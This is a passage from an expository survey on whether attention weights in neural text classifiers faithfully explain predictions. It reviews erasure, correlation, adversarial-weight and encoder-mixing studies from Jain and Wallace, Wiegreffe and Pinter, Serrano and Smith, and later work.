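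Gradients also had no general advantage at the top of the ranking. In 14 of the 24 models, erasing the item with the highest gradient changed fewer decisions than erasing the item with the largest weight. Gradients must therefore have gained their lead in texts that needed several erasures. In all 24 models, erasing the item with the highest product of weight and gradient changed more decisions than erasing the item with the largest weight. Someone who looks only at the darkest token of a heatmap would benefit from multiplying weights by gradients, but often not from using gradients alone.

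The flat models usually pooled hundreds of words, and softmax gives most of them tiny weights. With a recurrent encoder, the decision often changed only after a large share of all words was removed, so removing just the few dark words in a heatmap of the weights often left it unchanged. Even if some ranking found the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision, a set of hundreds of words would be of little use to a reader.

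### Recurrent, convolutional and absent encoders

Serrano and Smith suspected that recurrent encoders spread the signal of a few informative words over many hidden states, so that removing it takes many erasures. They tested this with a convolutional encoder, which computes each hidden state from a small window of neighbouring words, and with models that had no encoder. The table shows the flat models, with accuracies for Yahoo Answers, IMDB, Amazon and Yelp, in that order.

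| Encoder | What a hidden state draws on | Erasures needed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | The whole text | A large share of the words | 75.5, 49.1, 56.6, 62.3 |
| Convolutional | The word and two neighbours on each side | Far fewer | 73.1, 48.2, 54.4, 60.7 |
| None | The word alone | Fewest | 72.3, 45.4, 50.2, 58.2 |

Without an encoder, the weights generally ranked items as well as gradients did, or better, although ranking by the product of the two was still often the most efficient. The hierarchical models showed a weaker version of the same pattern when a convolutional encoder replaced the recurrent one. These models pool only a handful of sentences, so even a narrow convolutional window covers much of the text.

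Better weights don't explain all of the change. Random orders also changed decisions sooner in models without an encoder, which suggests that those decisions were already easier to change. Comparing weights with gradients is more informative, because both rankings are tested on the same decisions. Dropping the recurrent encoder also lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 6.4 percentage points.

Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and should not be used to justify a decision. Their encoder comparison agrees with Jain and Wallace's, but it does not assume that gradients are correct. It measures how many erasures it takes to change the model's decision, and that number is a fact about the model whichever ranking is used.

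### Are the yardsticks any good?

The correlation experiment is easier to criticize because it depends on gradients and leave-one-out being reasonable measures of importance. Jain and Wallace did not claim that either measure is a ground truth, and they admitted that how strong a correlation "should" be is subjective. They argued that poor agreement with several measures at once should worry anyone who relies on the weights.

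Leave-one-out can miss the importance of words that repeat the same information, as we saw with the five sentences about sport. If a review calls a film "dreadful" twice, deleting either occurrence may change nothing, so both appear unimportant. Deletion can also produce a text unlike any in the training data, so the output may shift for reasons unrelated to the missing word. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes to a word's vector, so it may not predict the effect of removing or replacing the word, which is a large change.

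Kendall's tau is also a problem because it counts all pairs of tokens equally, including those that hardly matter. Suppose that two methods rank the tokens of a 115-token text, the average length in the 20 Newsgroups data, and that they agree perfectly on the five most important tokens but order the other 110 at random. Of the 6,555 pairs, the 560 that include a top-five token are in the same order under both methods, and agreements and disagreements among the rest cancel out on average. Tau is then 560/6,555, or about 0.09. The 0.08 that Jain and Wallace measured on this dataset is therefore compatible with full agreement on the most important tokens.

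Jain and Wallace anticipated the objection that irrelevant tokens add noise, and gave two replies. First, such noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, yet those two measures agreed with each other better than either did with the weights, by more than 0.2 on average. Second, noise would not explain why the averaging encoder scored so much higher on the same texts. The second reply is stronger, because gradients and leave-one-out both change the same input and record the same output, so they may agree on the order of minor tokens for reasons that the weights don't share. The replies show that noise doesn't fully explain the weights' lower agreement with the other measures, but they don't show how often the top few tokens match. Jain and Wallace considered measuring that directly but saw no principled way to choose how many tokens to compare.

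In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) checked whether established explanation methods agree with each other. They used LIME and four methods based on gradients or activations. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP build on these two methods to approximate SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide the output among tokens. The models were a BiLSTM with attention pooling and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. DistilBERT has no pooling weights, so they used attention rollout, which multiplies the self-attention matrices of successive layers to get one number per token.

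| Average tau | BiLSTM, pooling weights | DistilBERT, self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| Among the five methods | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Between these methods and attention | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The first row leaves out pairs in which one method builds on the other. Across both models, agreement was 0.27 among the methods and 0.17 between the methods and attention. Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement with other methods is not a valid way to judge an explanation. If it were, at most one of the five methods could be close to correct for DistilBERT.

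The conclusion is compelling for DistilBERT, but the BiLSTM figures support Jain and Wallace, at least on sentiment. On IMDB reviews, Integrated Gradients agreed with DeepLIFT at 0.73 and with LIME at 0.65, while the pooling weights agreed with each of the five methods at only 0.20 to 0.25. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT might agree because they use similar computations, but that would not explain the agreement with LIME, which uses no gradients. The objection is stronger for tasks with two input texts. When the model had to decide whether two Quora questions had the same meaning, LIME and Integrated Gradients agreed at only 0.21.

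Neely, Schouten and colleagues (*A Song of (Dis)agreement*, 2022) added an example of how tau can mislead. Nearly all methods highlighted the word "technically" in one sentence from a film review, and the heatmaps looked much alike, but the average tau was 0.01. They also doubted that a single correct ranking exists. If two words together make one sentence contradict another, there is no basis for ranking one above the other.

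They advised trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match human intuition for the task, possibly alongside diagnostic tests. The human check would measure plausibility. The 2021 paper had recommended diagnostic tests alone, which is better advice for anyone interested in faithfulness.

### Tasks with a known answer

Another way to avoid the dispute is to design a task whose important inputs are known in advance. Haab (2022) proposed this in *Is Attention Interpretation?* for models that take an unordered set of items with one label for the whole set. In the classic version, a set is positive if it contains at least one item of a certain kind. Items of that kind are the important ones by definition, so one can score the weights on how well they separate these items from the rest, as with any yes-or-no classification.

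Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, computed a single score, AtteFa, for the faithfulness of attention weights. They used it to study two factors: how often informative elements occur in the input, and whether the encoder mixes in context. They then applied the score to several real two-class datasets. Frequency matters because when there are many informative elements, a model can ignore most of them and still answer correctly, so a low weight on one of them need not be a mistake.

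Tasks designed so that the important tokens are known in advance avoid the need for a disputed measure of importance, but the design only establishes which tokens matter in the data. Those tokens can be assumed to matter to the model only if it is accurate and has no other cue to rely on, which is easier to guarantee in an artificial dataset than in film reviews. An encoder that mixes context can also move information about an important token to another position before pooling. A low score for the weights would then correctly show that the heatmap misidentifies the important input tokens, but not that the weights misrank the hidden states.

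### Newer evidence from other kinds of attention

More recent studies have extended these tests to transformers, but they concern self-attention or cross-attention, so they bear on pooling weights only by analogy.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied BERT classifiers of film reviews. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, keeping the total constant. A recent version, AttnLRP, gives half of the relevance to the attention weights and half to the vectors they multiply. An older version, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and passes all the relevance through the vectors. The first two columns of results show each method's Pearson correlation with leave-one-out, on single sentences (SST) and on full reviews (IMDB).

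| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Removal test, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 3.14 |

Self-attention weights had almost no relation to leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the prediction changes when a token is removed, but the same was true of Integrated Gradients, a standard attribution method. On single sentences, the agreement between layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and leave-one-out more than doubled when LRP ignored the path through the attention weights.

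The last column casts doubt on leave-one-out itself. You and colleagues removed tokens one after another, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the gap between the model's outputs for the two orders. A larger gap means the ranking separates important from unimportant tokens better. On full reviews, both versions of LRP produced about twice the gap of leave-one-out. Redundancy is a likely reason, because long reviews repeat their verdict and leave-one-out removes only one token at a time. So a method that disagrees with leave-one-out on long texts may be the better of the two, and the same caution applies to the correlations from 2019. You and colleagues also note that they removed tokens by masking them, which may give the model inputs unlike those it was trained on.

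Attention rollout still did far worse than LRP on the removal test, so the weakness of the yardstick does not rescue the self-attention weights.

*Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) examined models that transcribe or translate English and Italian speech. Cross-attention computes new weights over the encoder's hidden states for every output token, much as in the translation model of Bahdanau and colleagues. As a reference, Papi, Fucci and colleagues masked random parts of the audio 20,000 times per recording and measured how much the prediction of each token changed.

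Weights averaged over all layers and heads correlated with this reference at 0.49 to 0.63, depending on the model, language and task. Single heads did worse and varied widely. Papi and colleagues describe the averaged weights as capturing about half of the input's relevance, which is generous because the square of the correlation, the usual measure of shared variation, is between 24% and 40%.

They also masked the encoder's hidden states instead of the audio, which tests the weights at the point where they act, as Serrano and Smith had done. The correlation rose to between 0.52 and 0.75. Mixing inside the encoder therefore explains part of the shortfall, but not the rest, because these masks are applied after the mixing. The weights are much faster to obtain than the reference. For the smallest model, computing the reference for the test recordings took about 27 hours. Transcribing them took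 two and a half minutes and yields the weights with no extra computation. The rough indication they give may be enough for tasks such as estimating when each word was spoken.

scGPT and Geneformer are transformers trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells, with genes as tokens. Some researchers take a large self-attention weight between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this inference against experiments in which biologists had reduced the activity of one gene and recorded which others changed.

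The measure was AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen affected gene above a randomly chosen unaffected one, where guessing gives 0.5. In a leukaemia cell line, Geneformer's weights reached 0.704, and the correlation between the two genes' activity reached 0.703. The variance of each gene's activity, which requires no second gene or neural network, reached 0.881. Adding the weights to a predictor built on simple statistics like these did not improve it. In a retinal cell line, the weights beat the correlation, 0.748 to 0.658, but added almost nothing to the simple statistics.

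These results concern whether the weights reveal how genes affect each other in a cell, not whether they reveal what the model relied on. Kendiukhov came closer to the second question by switching off attention heads in Geneformer. Switching off the 50 heads, out of 324, whose weights best matched known regulatory links did not significantly reduce the AUROC for picking out the affected genes, whereas switching off 20 random heads did. Yet switching off heads that matched regulatory links changed the model's raw output 23 times as much as switching off an equal number of random heads, so they clearly mattered to the model's computation.

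## If other weights give the same prediction, is the heatmap wrong?

Jain and Wallace had a second argument against heatmaps, which does not depend on gradients, leave-one-out or any other measure of importance. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. A heatmap explains a prediction only if the heavily weighted tokens are responsible for it.
2. If they are responsible, shifting the weight to very different tokens should change the prediction.
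3. For many texts, very different weights produce almost the same prediction.
4. For those texts, therefore, the heatmap does not tell us why the model made its prediction.

They added that weights that yield the same output are as plausible an explanation as the original ones. Step 3 is a claim about actual models, which they tested in two ways. Most of the later dispute is about what follows from step 3.

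### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

In the simpler test, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states of a text fixed, shuffled its pooling weights among the tokens at random and reran the classifier. They did this 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the output. They measured change by total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. With two classes, this is the change in the probability of either class. For many texts the median change was small, even when a single token had held a large share of the weight.

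The other test was a deliberate search for weights as different as possible from the original ones. To compare two sets of weights a and b, Jain and Wallace used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(a, b) = ½ KL(a ‖ m) + ½ KL(b ‖ m)

Here m is the average of a and b, and KL(a ‖ m) is the sum of aᵢ ln(aᵢ/mᵢ) over all tokens. The JSD is 0 when the weights are identical and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when no token has weight in both sets. For each text, an optimizer searched for the weights with the highest JSD from the originals that changed the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering, where there are more possible outputs. The JSD it reached was often close to the maximum, and texts with one dominant weight were only slightly harder to manipulate.

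Jain and Wallace's best-known example is a negative film review that contains the phrase "what a waste of time". The original heatmap highlights "waste", and the model gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. The search moved the weight to "was", and the probability stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed the probability by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

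The diabetes records were again an exception. For records with the diagnosis, the search found only weights fairly close to the originals, in line with the shuffling results.

### Why the output leaves so much freedom

A linear classifier computes the score S = a₁e₁ + … + aₙeₙ from the token weights a₁, …, aₙ. Any non-negative weights that sum to one and give the same S produce exactly the same output. The n weights only have to satisfy these two equations, and an average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so many other sets of weights can give the same prediction.

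The prediction still limits some of the weights. In "a dull film", weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gave a score of −0.79. Weights of 0, 0.37 and 0.63 give the same score, so the darkest word could be "film" instead of "a". But any weights that produce this score must give "dull" a weight between 0.29 and 0.37, because no other token provides strong evidence. The diabetes records also have only a few near-certain signs of the diagnosis, so their weights are probably hard to manipulate too.

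Suppose instead that a recurrent encoder had spread the review's negative sentiment across the whole text, so that the evidence at the three positions was −0.7, −0.9 and −0.8. Whatever the weights, the score would then lie between −0.9 and −0.7, and the probability of a positive review would lie between 0.29 and 0.33.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020) found in *Staying True to Your Word* that trained models often come close to this situation. They passed each hidden state through the classifier by itself, as if it had all the weight. In one sentence from a film review, most hidden states on their own gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. Across each dataset, the average probability from a single hidden state was 0.89 for AG News, 0.71 for short film reviews (SST), 0.63 for IMDB and 0.57 for records of patients with anemia, where 0.5 would mean no evidence either way.

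This weakens the argument about "waste" and "was". If the hidden state at "was" contains information about "waste", the word "waste" may be responsible for the prediction under both sets of weights. The example still shows that the heatmap overstates how much the prediction depended on the weight at "waste".

### The reply of Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation experiments convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights for two reasons. First, a scoring function computes the weights, and training adjusts this function together with the encoder and the classifier. Jain and Wallace bypassed the function and chose new weights for each text separately, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce those weights. Second, an explanation need not be unique. Several weightings of the hidden states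 may support the same prediction, but the model still used one in particular.

Jain and Wallace revised their paper after an early version of this criticism appeared online. They concede that the adversarial weights might be unlikely under the scoring function, and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations. They think a model should then highlight all of them, but accept that someone might be satisfied with one sufficient explanation.

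Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement to different assumptions about faithfulness, which they state but don't defend. Jain and Wallace's test relies on the assumption that a model which makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly, so its explanations should also be similar. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, a counterexample has to be a whole model that makes the same predictions with different weights.

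According to Bibal and colleagues, Ju and colleagues went further in 2021 and argued that manipulating the weights is meaningless because the resulting network is not a trained model. That goes too far, because changing one part of a system and observing the output is an ordinary way to find out what the part does, even if training would never have produced the changed version. Serrano and Smith's erasures work this way. The objection is stronger against the claim that the new weights explain the prediction equally well, because a single scoring function has to serve every text and may be unable to produce the weights that the search found.

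In the slides for their talk, Wiegreffe and Pinter say that faithful weights should be necessary for good performance, hard to manipulate, and useful in a model without context. They test these requirements in four experiments on six two-class datasets from Jain and Wallace, using the same kind of BiLSTM.

### Do the weights affect the output?

To test whether learned weights are necessary, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a version of each model with equal weights on all hidden states. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that the model finds. In a related test, Tutek and Šnajder took networks trained with learned weights and either replaced those weights with equal ones or shuffled them. The table shows the losses in hundredths of F1 for models that compute scores with the tanh formula.

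| Dataset | F1, learned weights | F1, trained with equal weights | Loss, equal weights after training | Loss, shuffled after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | F1 fell to 0 | F1 fell to 0 |
| Anemia (chronic or acute) | 0.938 | 0.899 | 21.6 | 22.4 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 10.0 | 13.4 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 9.8 | 14.1 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 2.3 | 3.9 |

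Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the two news datasets are unsuitable for the debate, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They dropped both from the remaining experiments and kept SST as a borderline case.

The last two columns suggest that this rule is too strict. A network trained with equal weights can adapt its encoder to them, so its accuracy shows whether the task requires learned weights, not whether a network that has learned weights relies on them. On 20 Newsgroups, training with equal weights worked almost as well as training with learned ones, but a network that had learned weights lost 10 to 14 points without them.

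The losses also qualify Jain and Wallace's shuffling result. Shuffling can change many decisions across a dataset even when the median change in output is small, and it clearly hurt performance on IMDB and the anemia records. The weights therefore influence the output of these trained classifiers, though how much varies greatly. The influence also seems to shrink as the encoder gets deeper. Replacing the learned weights with equal ones on IMDB lowered the score by 10.0, 3.1 and 1.2 points with one, two and three recurrent layers, respectively. Tutek and Šnajder describe these multilayer results as preliminary.

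Tasks that involve two texts may depend more on the weights. According to Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth and colleagues found that altering learned weights significantly reduced performance in translation and natural language inference.

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, deny that such experiments can reveal causes. They use the philosopher James Woodward's theory, in which a causal explanation requires a "surgical" intervention that changes one variable and holds the other relevant ones constant. They argue that such an intervention is impossible for pooling weights, because the weights depend on all the earlier layers, and conclude that weights alone cannot causally explain a model's behaviour.

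But the hidden states are already complete when the pooling layer computes the weights. An experimenter can store them, insert new weights and rerun the classifier, as Jain and Wallace did. This isolates the direct effect of the weights for given hidden states, but not the effect of a word, because changing a word also changes the hidden states. Grimsley and colleagues have a point here. A heatmap drawn over words suggests a causal claim about those words, which an experiment on the weights alone does not test.

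### Can a whole model learn to attend elsewhere?

Wiegreffe and Pinter first measured how much weights vary without an adversary by training each model eight times with different random starting values. On SST, the weights were surprisingly stable. On records in the diabetes dataset without the diagnosis, they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights looked less remarkable.

When heatmaps vary between training runs, each may still be faithful to its own model, but a heatmap from one run is poor evidence about which words the task requires. Stability does not prove that a heatmap is faithful, either. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) tested a detector of fake speech under two conditions and found stable attention maps in both. The weights agreed with the results of interventions in only one condition, where the correlation was 0.62.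 In the other, it was −0.28 and not statistically significant.

The most direct answer to the question of uniqueness is a model trained to disagree with the original about the weights while agreeing about the predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained such an adversary for each dataset by minimizing

L = TVD(y′, y) − λ KL(a′ ‖ a)

where y and a are the original model's output and weights for a text, and y′ and a′ are the adversary's. The number λ sets how strongly training rewards different weights. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this method has to produce all the weights with one scoring function. The table compares F1 scores for two values of λ, with the average JSD from the original weights in brackets.

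| Dataset | Original | Adversary, moderately different weights | Adversary, λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 (0.41) | 0.690 (0.65) |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 (0.48) | 0.938 (0.58) |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 (0.51) | 0.815 (0.62) |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 (0.41) | 0.905 (0.62) |

So trained models with quite different weights exist. On IMDB, the adversary reached a JSD of 0.62, not far from the maximum of 0.69, and was as accurate as the original. Its probabilities differed from the original's by only 0.022 on average. The diabetes records were the only dataset on which strongly different weights lowered accuracy much.

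Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that most of their results support the claim that weights are easy to manipulate, but they argue that the search over individual texts greatly exaggerated how easy it is. In a positive review that begins "brilliant and moving performances", the search had put all the weight on one arbitrary token. The trained adversary could not move as far from the original weights, and it gave several tokens more than 0.1 each. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, a later summary for general readers, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) wrote that alternative weights exist but are not necessarily as common as others had claimed, and that how useful weights are depends on the task.

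Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, interpret the adversary as a sign that attention is not always a faithful explanation. Their inference assumes that models with the same predictions must reason in the same way, which is doubtful. A long review often repeats its verdict, so two models could reach the same label from different sentences. Each heatmap could then be faithful to its own model. The adversaries do show that we cannot infer a model's token weights from its predictions, even if we know its predictions for every text in a test set.

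Tutek and Šnajder repeated the experiment but found it hard to interpret. An adversary that has to copy the original model's outputs also has to copy its mistakes, which may lead it to use the same patterns in the data and therefore similar weights. The experiment could therefore underestimate how much the weights of equally good models can differ. Training the adversary on the correct labels would avoid this restriction, but the two models would then make different predictions, so different heatmaps would be less surprising.

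Their other reason is that the JSD cannot distinguish a reasonable alternative from an absurd one. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "boring", moving all the weight from one to the other gives the maximum divergence, just as moving it to "the" would. Tutek and Šnajder would make this distinction by asking which words people consider relevant to the task. That would help describe the alternatives, but it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

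Tutek and Šnajder also disagree with Wiegreffe and Pinter about what robustness means. Both pairs accept that a model may keep its prediction when the token weights change. But Tutek and Šnajder trust a heatmap more when the prediction is fragile, meaning that it changes with the weights, because fewer other weightings then give the same prediction. They later trained models to be more fragile in this sense. The "dull" example supports them, but fragility shows only that the output depends on the weights, not that the token with the largest weight matters most.

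### Are the alternative weights equally good guides to the text?

Wiegreffe and Pinter's remaining experiment tested whether the weights identify useful words. They trained a simple network that processes each word without context, and imposed token weights on it during training and testing. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help this network even though another model produced them. The table shows F1 scores, with weights from the adversary trained at λ = 0.001 in the last row.

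| Weights in the context-free network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights worked better than equal weights on every dataset, and better than weights the simple network learned. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that the weights are not arbitrary and capture something about the words' importance that does not depend on the model. The adversary's weights did worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. They may reproduce the original model's predictions inside the adversary, but they are not interchangeable with the original weights in the simple network.

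These results support using the weights to rank words, with two reservations. The BiLSTM processed the whole text before computing its weights, so the weights could carry information about context or even about the model's prediction, much as the weight of "good" rose with the rating in the restaurant reviews that Yang and colleagues studied. Also, a word that is useful to a second model may not have driven the first model's prediction.

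The adversary's failure on film reviews is also ambiguous. The adversary may attend to positions where the word reveals little about the verdict but the hidden state contains it. The simple network receives only the words at those positions, so it would fail even if the adversary's heatmap showed exactly where the adversary got its information.

On the anemia records, the adversary's weights were as useful as the original ones, scoring 0.932 against 0.931. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the dataset, in which most records are positive and positive records tend to contain a few telling words, which makes the useful weights hard to replace. The adversary's weights therefore stayed closer to the original ones, with a JSD of 0.58 compared with more than 0.61 on the other datasets.

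The class imbalance alone cannot explain the result. About 64% of the test records are positive, so a model that labelled every record positive would have an F1 of 0.78, and even equal weights reached 0.873. The difference in JSD also looks small, but two heatmaps can agree a good deal even when their JSD is high. If the original model gave all its weight to one word and the adversary left only 6% there, the JSD would be 0.58. In a record of about 2,200 tokens, 6% is still about 130 times an equal share, so both heatmaps could highlight the same word.

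In that case the adversary would not offer a real alternative explanation. If it had instead found other words that work just as well, this would be the best example for Jain and Wallace, since neither heatmap would be the only useful one. The F1 scores are compatible with both possibilities. Comparing the most heavily weighted words in the two models would help decide between them.

Bastings and Filippova doubt that the weights are worth defending as a ranking. They argue that if a developer wants to know which input words mattered most, methods such as gradient times input or layer-wise relevance propagation address that question directly and follow the computation from input to output. A gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. Bibal and colleagues reply that a model learns its weights anyway, so it would be useful if the weights could also serve as explanations. They add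 that the dispute has prompted work on making the weights more faithful, but they consider how to measure faithfulness an open question, partly because researchers have tested different tasks and architectures.

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, tested the ranking in another way, using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They ranked each text's hidden states by weight, grouped states of the same rank across texts, and estimated how much information each group carried about the model's output. To make the estimate feasible, they first sorted the hidden states into 50 to 200 clusters of similar states.

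They ranked the groups by weight and by information, then compared the rankings using a version of Kendall's tau that penalizes errors near the top more heavily. For a BiLSTM with the tanh scoring formula, tau averaged 0.92, so groups with larger weights nearly always carried more information. Averaged over three kinds of encoder, however, tau was 0.80 with the tanh formula but only 0.45 with the simpler dot product. The weights were also unreliable when they were close to each other, so small differences in shade mean little.

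To find out where the agreement came from, Wen and colleagues froze parts of the BiLSTM model. When they froze the weights and retrained the encoder and the classifier, tau fell on every dataset, by 0.07 to 1.70. When they froze the hidden states and retrained only the scoring function, tau stayed the same or rose slightly. So the scoring function seems to learn where the informative hidden states are.

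This appears to conflict with Serrano and Smith, who found that weights often rank hidden states poorly. But Serrano and Smith tested erasures on individual texts, while Wen and colleagues averaged over all texts at each rank. Tau can therefore be close to 1 even if the largest weight is misleading in many texts. A hidden state can also be informative about the output without affecting it, for example because it repeats what other states contain.

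Wen and colleagues then trained adversaries with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method. Tau fell by only 0.02 to 0.09, which they took as evidence that the link between weights and information is robust. But on AG News, the JSD between the adversary's weights and the original ones was 0.66, almost the maximum, while the outputs differed by less than 0.01. Two models can therefore weight largely different tokens, make nearly the same predictions and both do well on this test. In each model, the weights can be a good guide to which hidden states are informative, even if they are not the only possible account of the prediction. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers hidden states and not input words, so even a tau of 1 would not show that the darkest words in a heatmap were the most informative.

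## Does the weight on a position measure the word there?

A pooling layer assigns weights to hidden states, and a heatmap shows those weights as shading on words. Reading the heatmap as a ranking of words assumes that each hidden state mostly represents the word at its position. But encoders are designed to make each hidden state depend on the surrounding words, so "good" gets a different vector after "not" than after "very". This mixing improves accuracy, but it can also move the information that decides a prediction away from the word it came from.

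### How information spreads between positions

An LSTM's hidden state carries information forwards. In "a dull film", the hidden state at "film" can therefore contain information about "dull", but the state at "a" cannot. In a BiLSTM, which also reads backwards, all three states can contain it. How much they contain depends on what the network has learned to keep. Serrano and Smith mention Koehn and Knowles's observation that recurrent encoders in translation sometimes shifted a word's information, so that the attention weights pointed to the word next to the right one.

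In a transformer that reads in both directions, such as BERT, the first layer mixes the words' own vectors, and each later layer mixes vectors that are already mixtures. Every layer also adds back each position's previous vector, so part of the original word can survive, but the architecture doesn't determine how much.

In left-to-right (causal) transformers, which include most language models that generate text, information moves only forwards. In "The film was not good.", the state at "not" therefore contains nothing about "good", however many layers the model has. The full stop is the first position that can represent the complete sentence.

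### A decisive word with the weakest evidence

Suppose three words carry evidence of 0, −3 and 0 on their own, so only the middle word matters. An encoder then replaces each hidden state with the average of itself and its immediate neighbours. The evidence u · hᵢ is linear in the hidden state, so it is averaged in the same way.

| Position | Evidence before mixing | Evidence after mixing | Pooling weight | Share of the original word in the pooled vector |
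|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (0 − 3)/2 = −1.5 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| 2 | −3 | (0 − 3 + 0)/3 = −1.0 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0 | (−3 + 0)/2 = −1.5 | 0.45 | 0.26 |

The position of the decisive word now has the weakest evidence. Every possible weighting gives a score between −1.5 and −1.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.18 to 0.27 that the text is positive. The weights in the table are one example, and training could well produce similar ones, since Sun and Lu showed that it tends to shift weight towards hidden states with strong evidence for the correct label.

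The last column gives each original word's share of the pooled vector. The middle word contributes through all three positions, so its total share is 0.45/2 + 0.10/3 + 0.45/2 = 0.48. It has the palest shade in the heatmap but the largest share of the pooled vector, and it accounts for the entire score of −1.45.

Erasing the word and erasing the weight on its position also have opposite effects. Setting the weight at position 2 to zero and rescaling the others changes the score from −1.45 to −1.5, which slightly strengthens the negative prediction. Deleting the middle word before the encoder runs leaves no evidence, so the probability rises to 0.5.

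A second layer of the same averaging would give evidence of −1.25, −1.33 and −1.25. The choice of weights could then change the score by at most 0.08, compared with 3 without an encoder. In a left-to-right version, each state is averaged only with the one before it. A single layer then gives 0, −1.5 and −1.5, so the third word looks as important as the second even though it carries no evidence of its own.

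Real encoders learn how much to mix information across positions, and the proportions vary from text to text. We therefore have to measure how closely each hidden state still represents the word at its position.

### How much of a token remains at its position

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) first tested whether a token can still be identified from its hidden state in BERT. They used 408 pairs of sentences, averaging 58 tokens per pair. For each layer, they trained a linear map from hidden states back to BERT's input vectors, then picked the token in the same text whose input vector was closest in direction to the map's output. At the last layer, this identified the right token 93% of the time, compared with 1.7% for random guessing.

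Their second method measured how much each input token influences a hidden state. They computed how strongly the state responds to a very small change in each token's input vector, then divided each response by the total so that the shares sum to one.

| Layer | Median share of the state's own token | States in which another token has the largest share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
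| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

After the last layer, almost 90% of a typical hidden state's sensitivity is to tokens other than its own. Its own token still has about six times the influence it would have if all tokens counted equally, and much of the rest comes from close neighbours, so a heatmap may often be off by only a few words. Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs had more influence over their own states than determiners, prepositions and pronouns did, so a large weight is a better guide to a word's importance when it falls on "dreadful" than when it falls on "of".

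The two results are compatible because identifying a token takes little information, since the map only has to distinguish it from a few dozen others in the same text. A hidden state can therefore be recognizable as that of "film" even if the information the classifier uses from it came from "dull". The input vectors also encode each token's position, which could help the map, but Brunner and colleagues doubt that this explains the identification result because earlier work had found that BERT discards much of its positional information after the third layer.

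These shares can't be applied directly to a classifier, because they measure the response of the whole hidden state. A linear classifier uses only the component along its vector u, where a token's share may be larger or smaller. BERT's original training also included predicting missing tokens at their own positions, which rewards keeping track of which token belongs at each position. Training an encoder only to classify texts doesn't reward this.

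Meister, Lazov and colleagues (*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, 2021) measured the same kind of influence in trained classifiers. They summarized it as an entropy that is 0 if a hidden state depends on a single word and 1 if it depends equally on all of them. For a BiLSTM, the average was 0.71 on IMDB reviews, 0.75 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.93 on the short film reviews of SST. In an IMDB review of average length (179 tokens), 0.71 corresponds to influence spread evenly over about 40 tokens.

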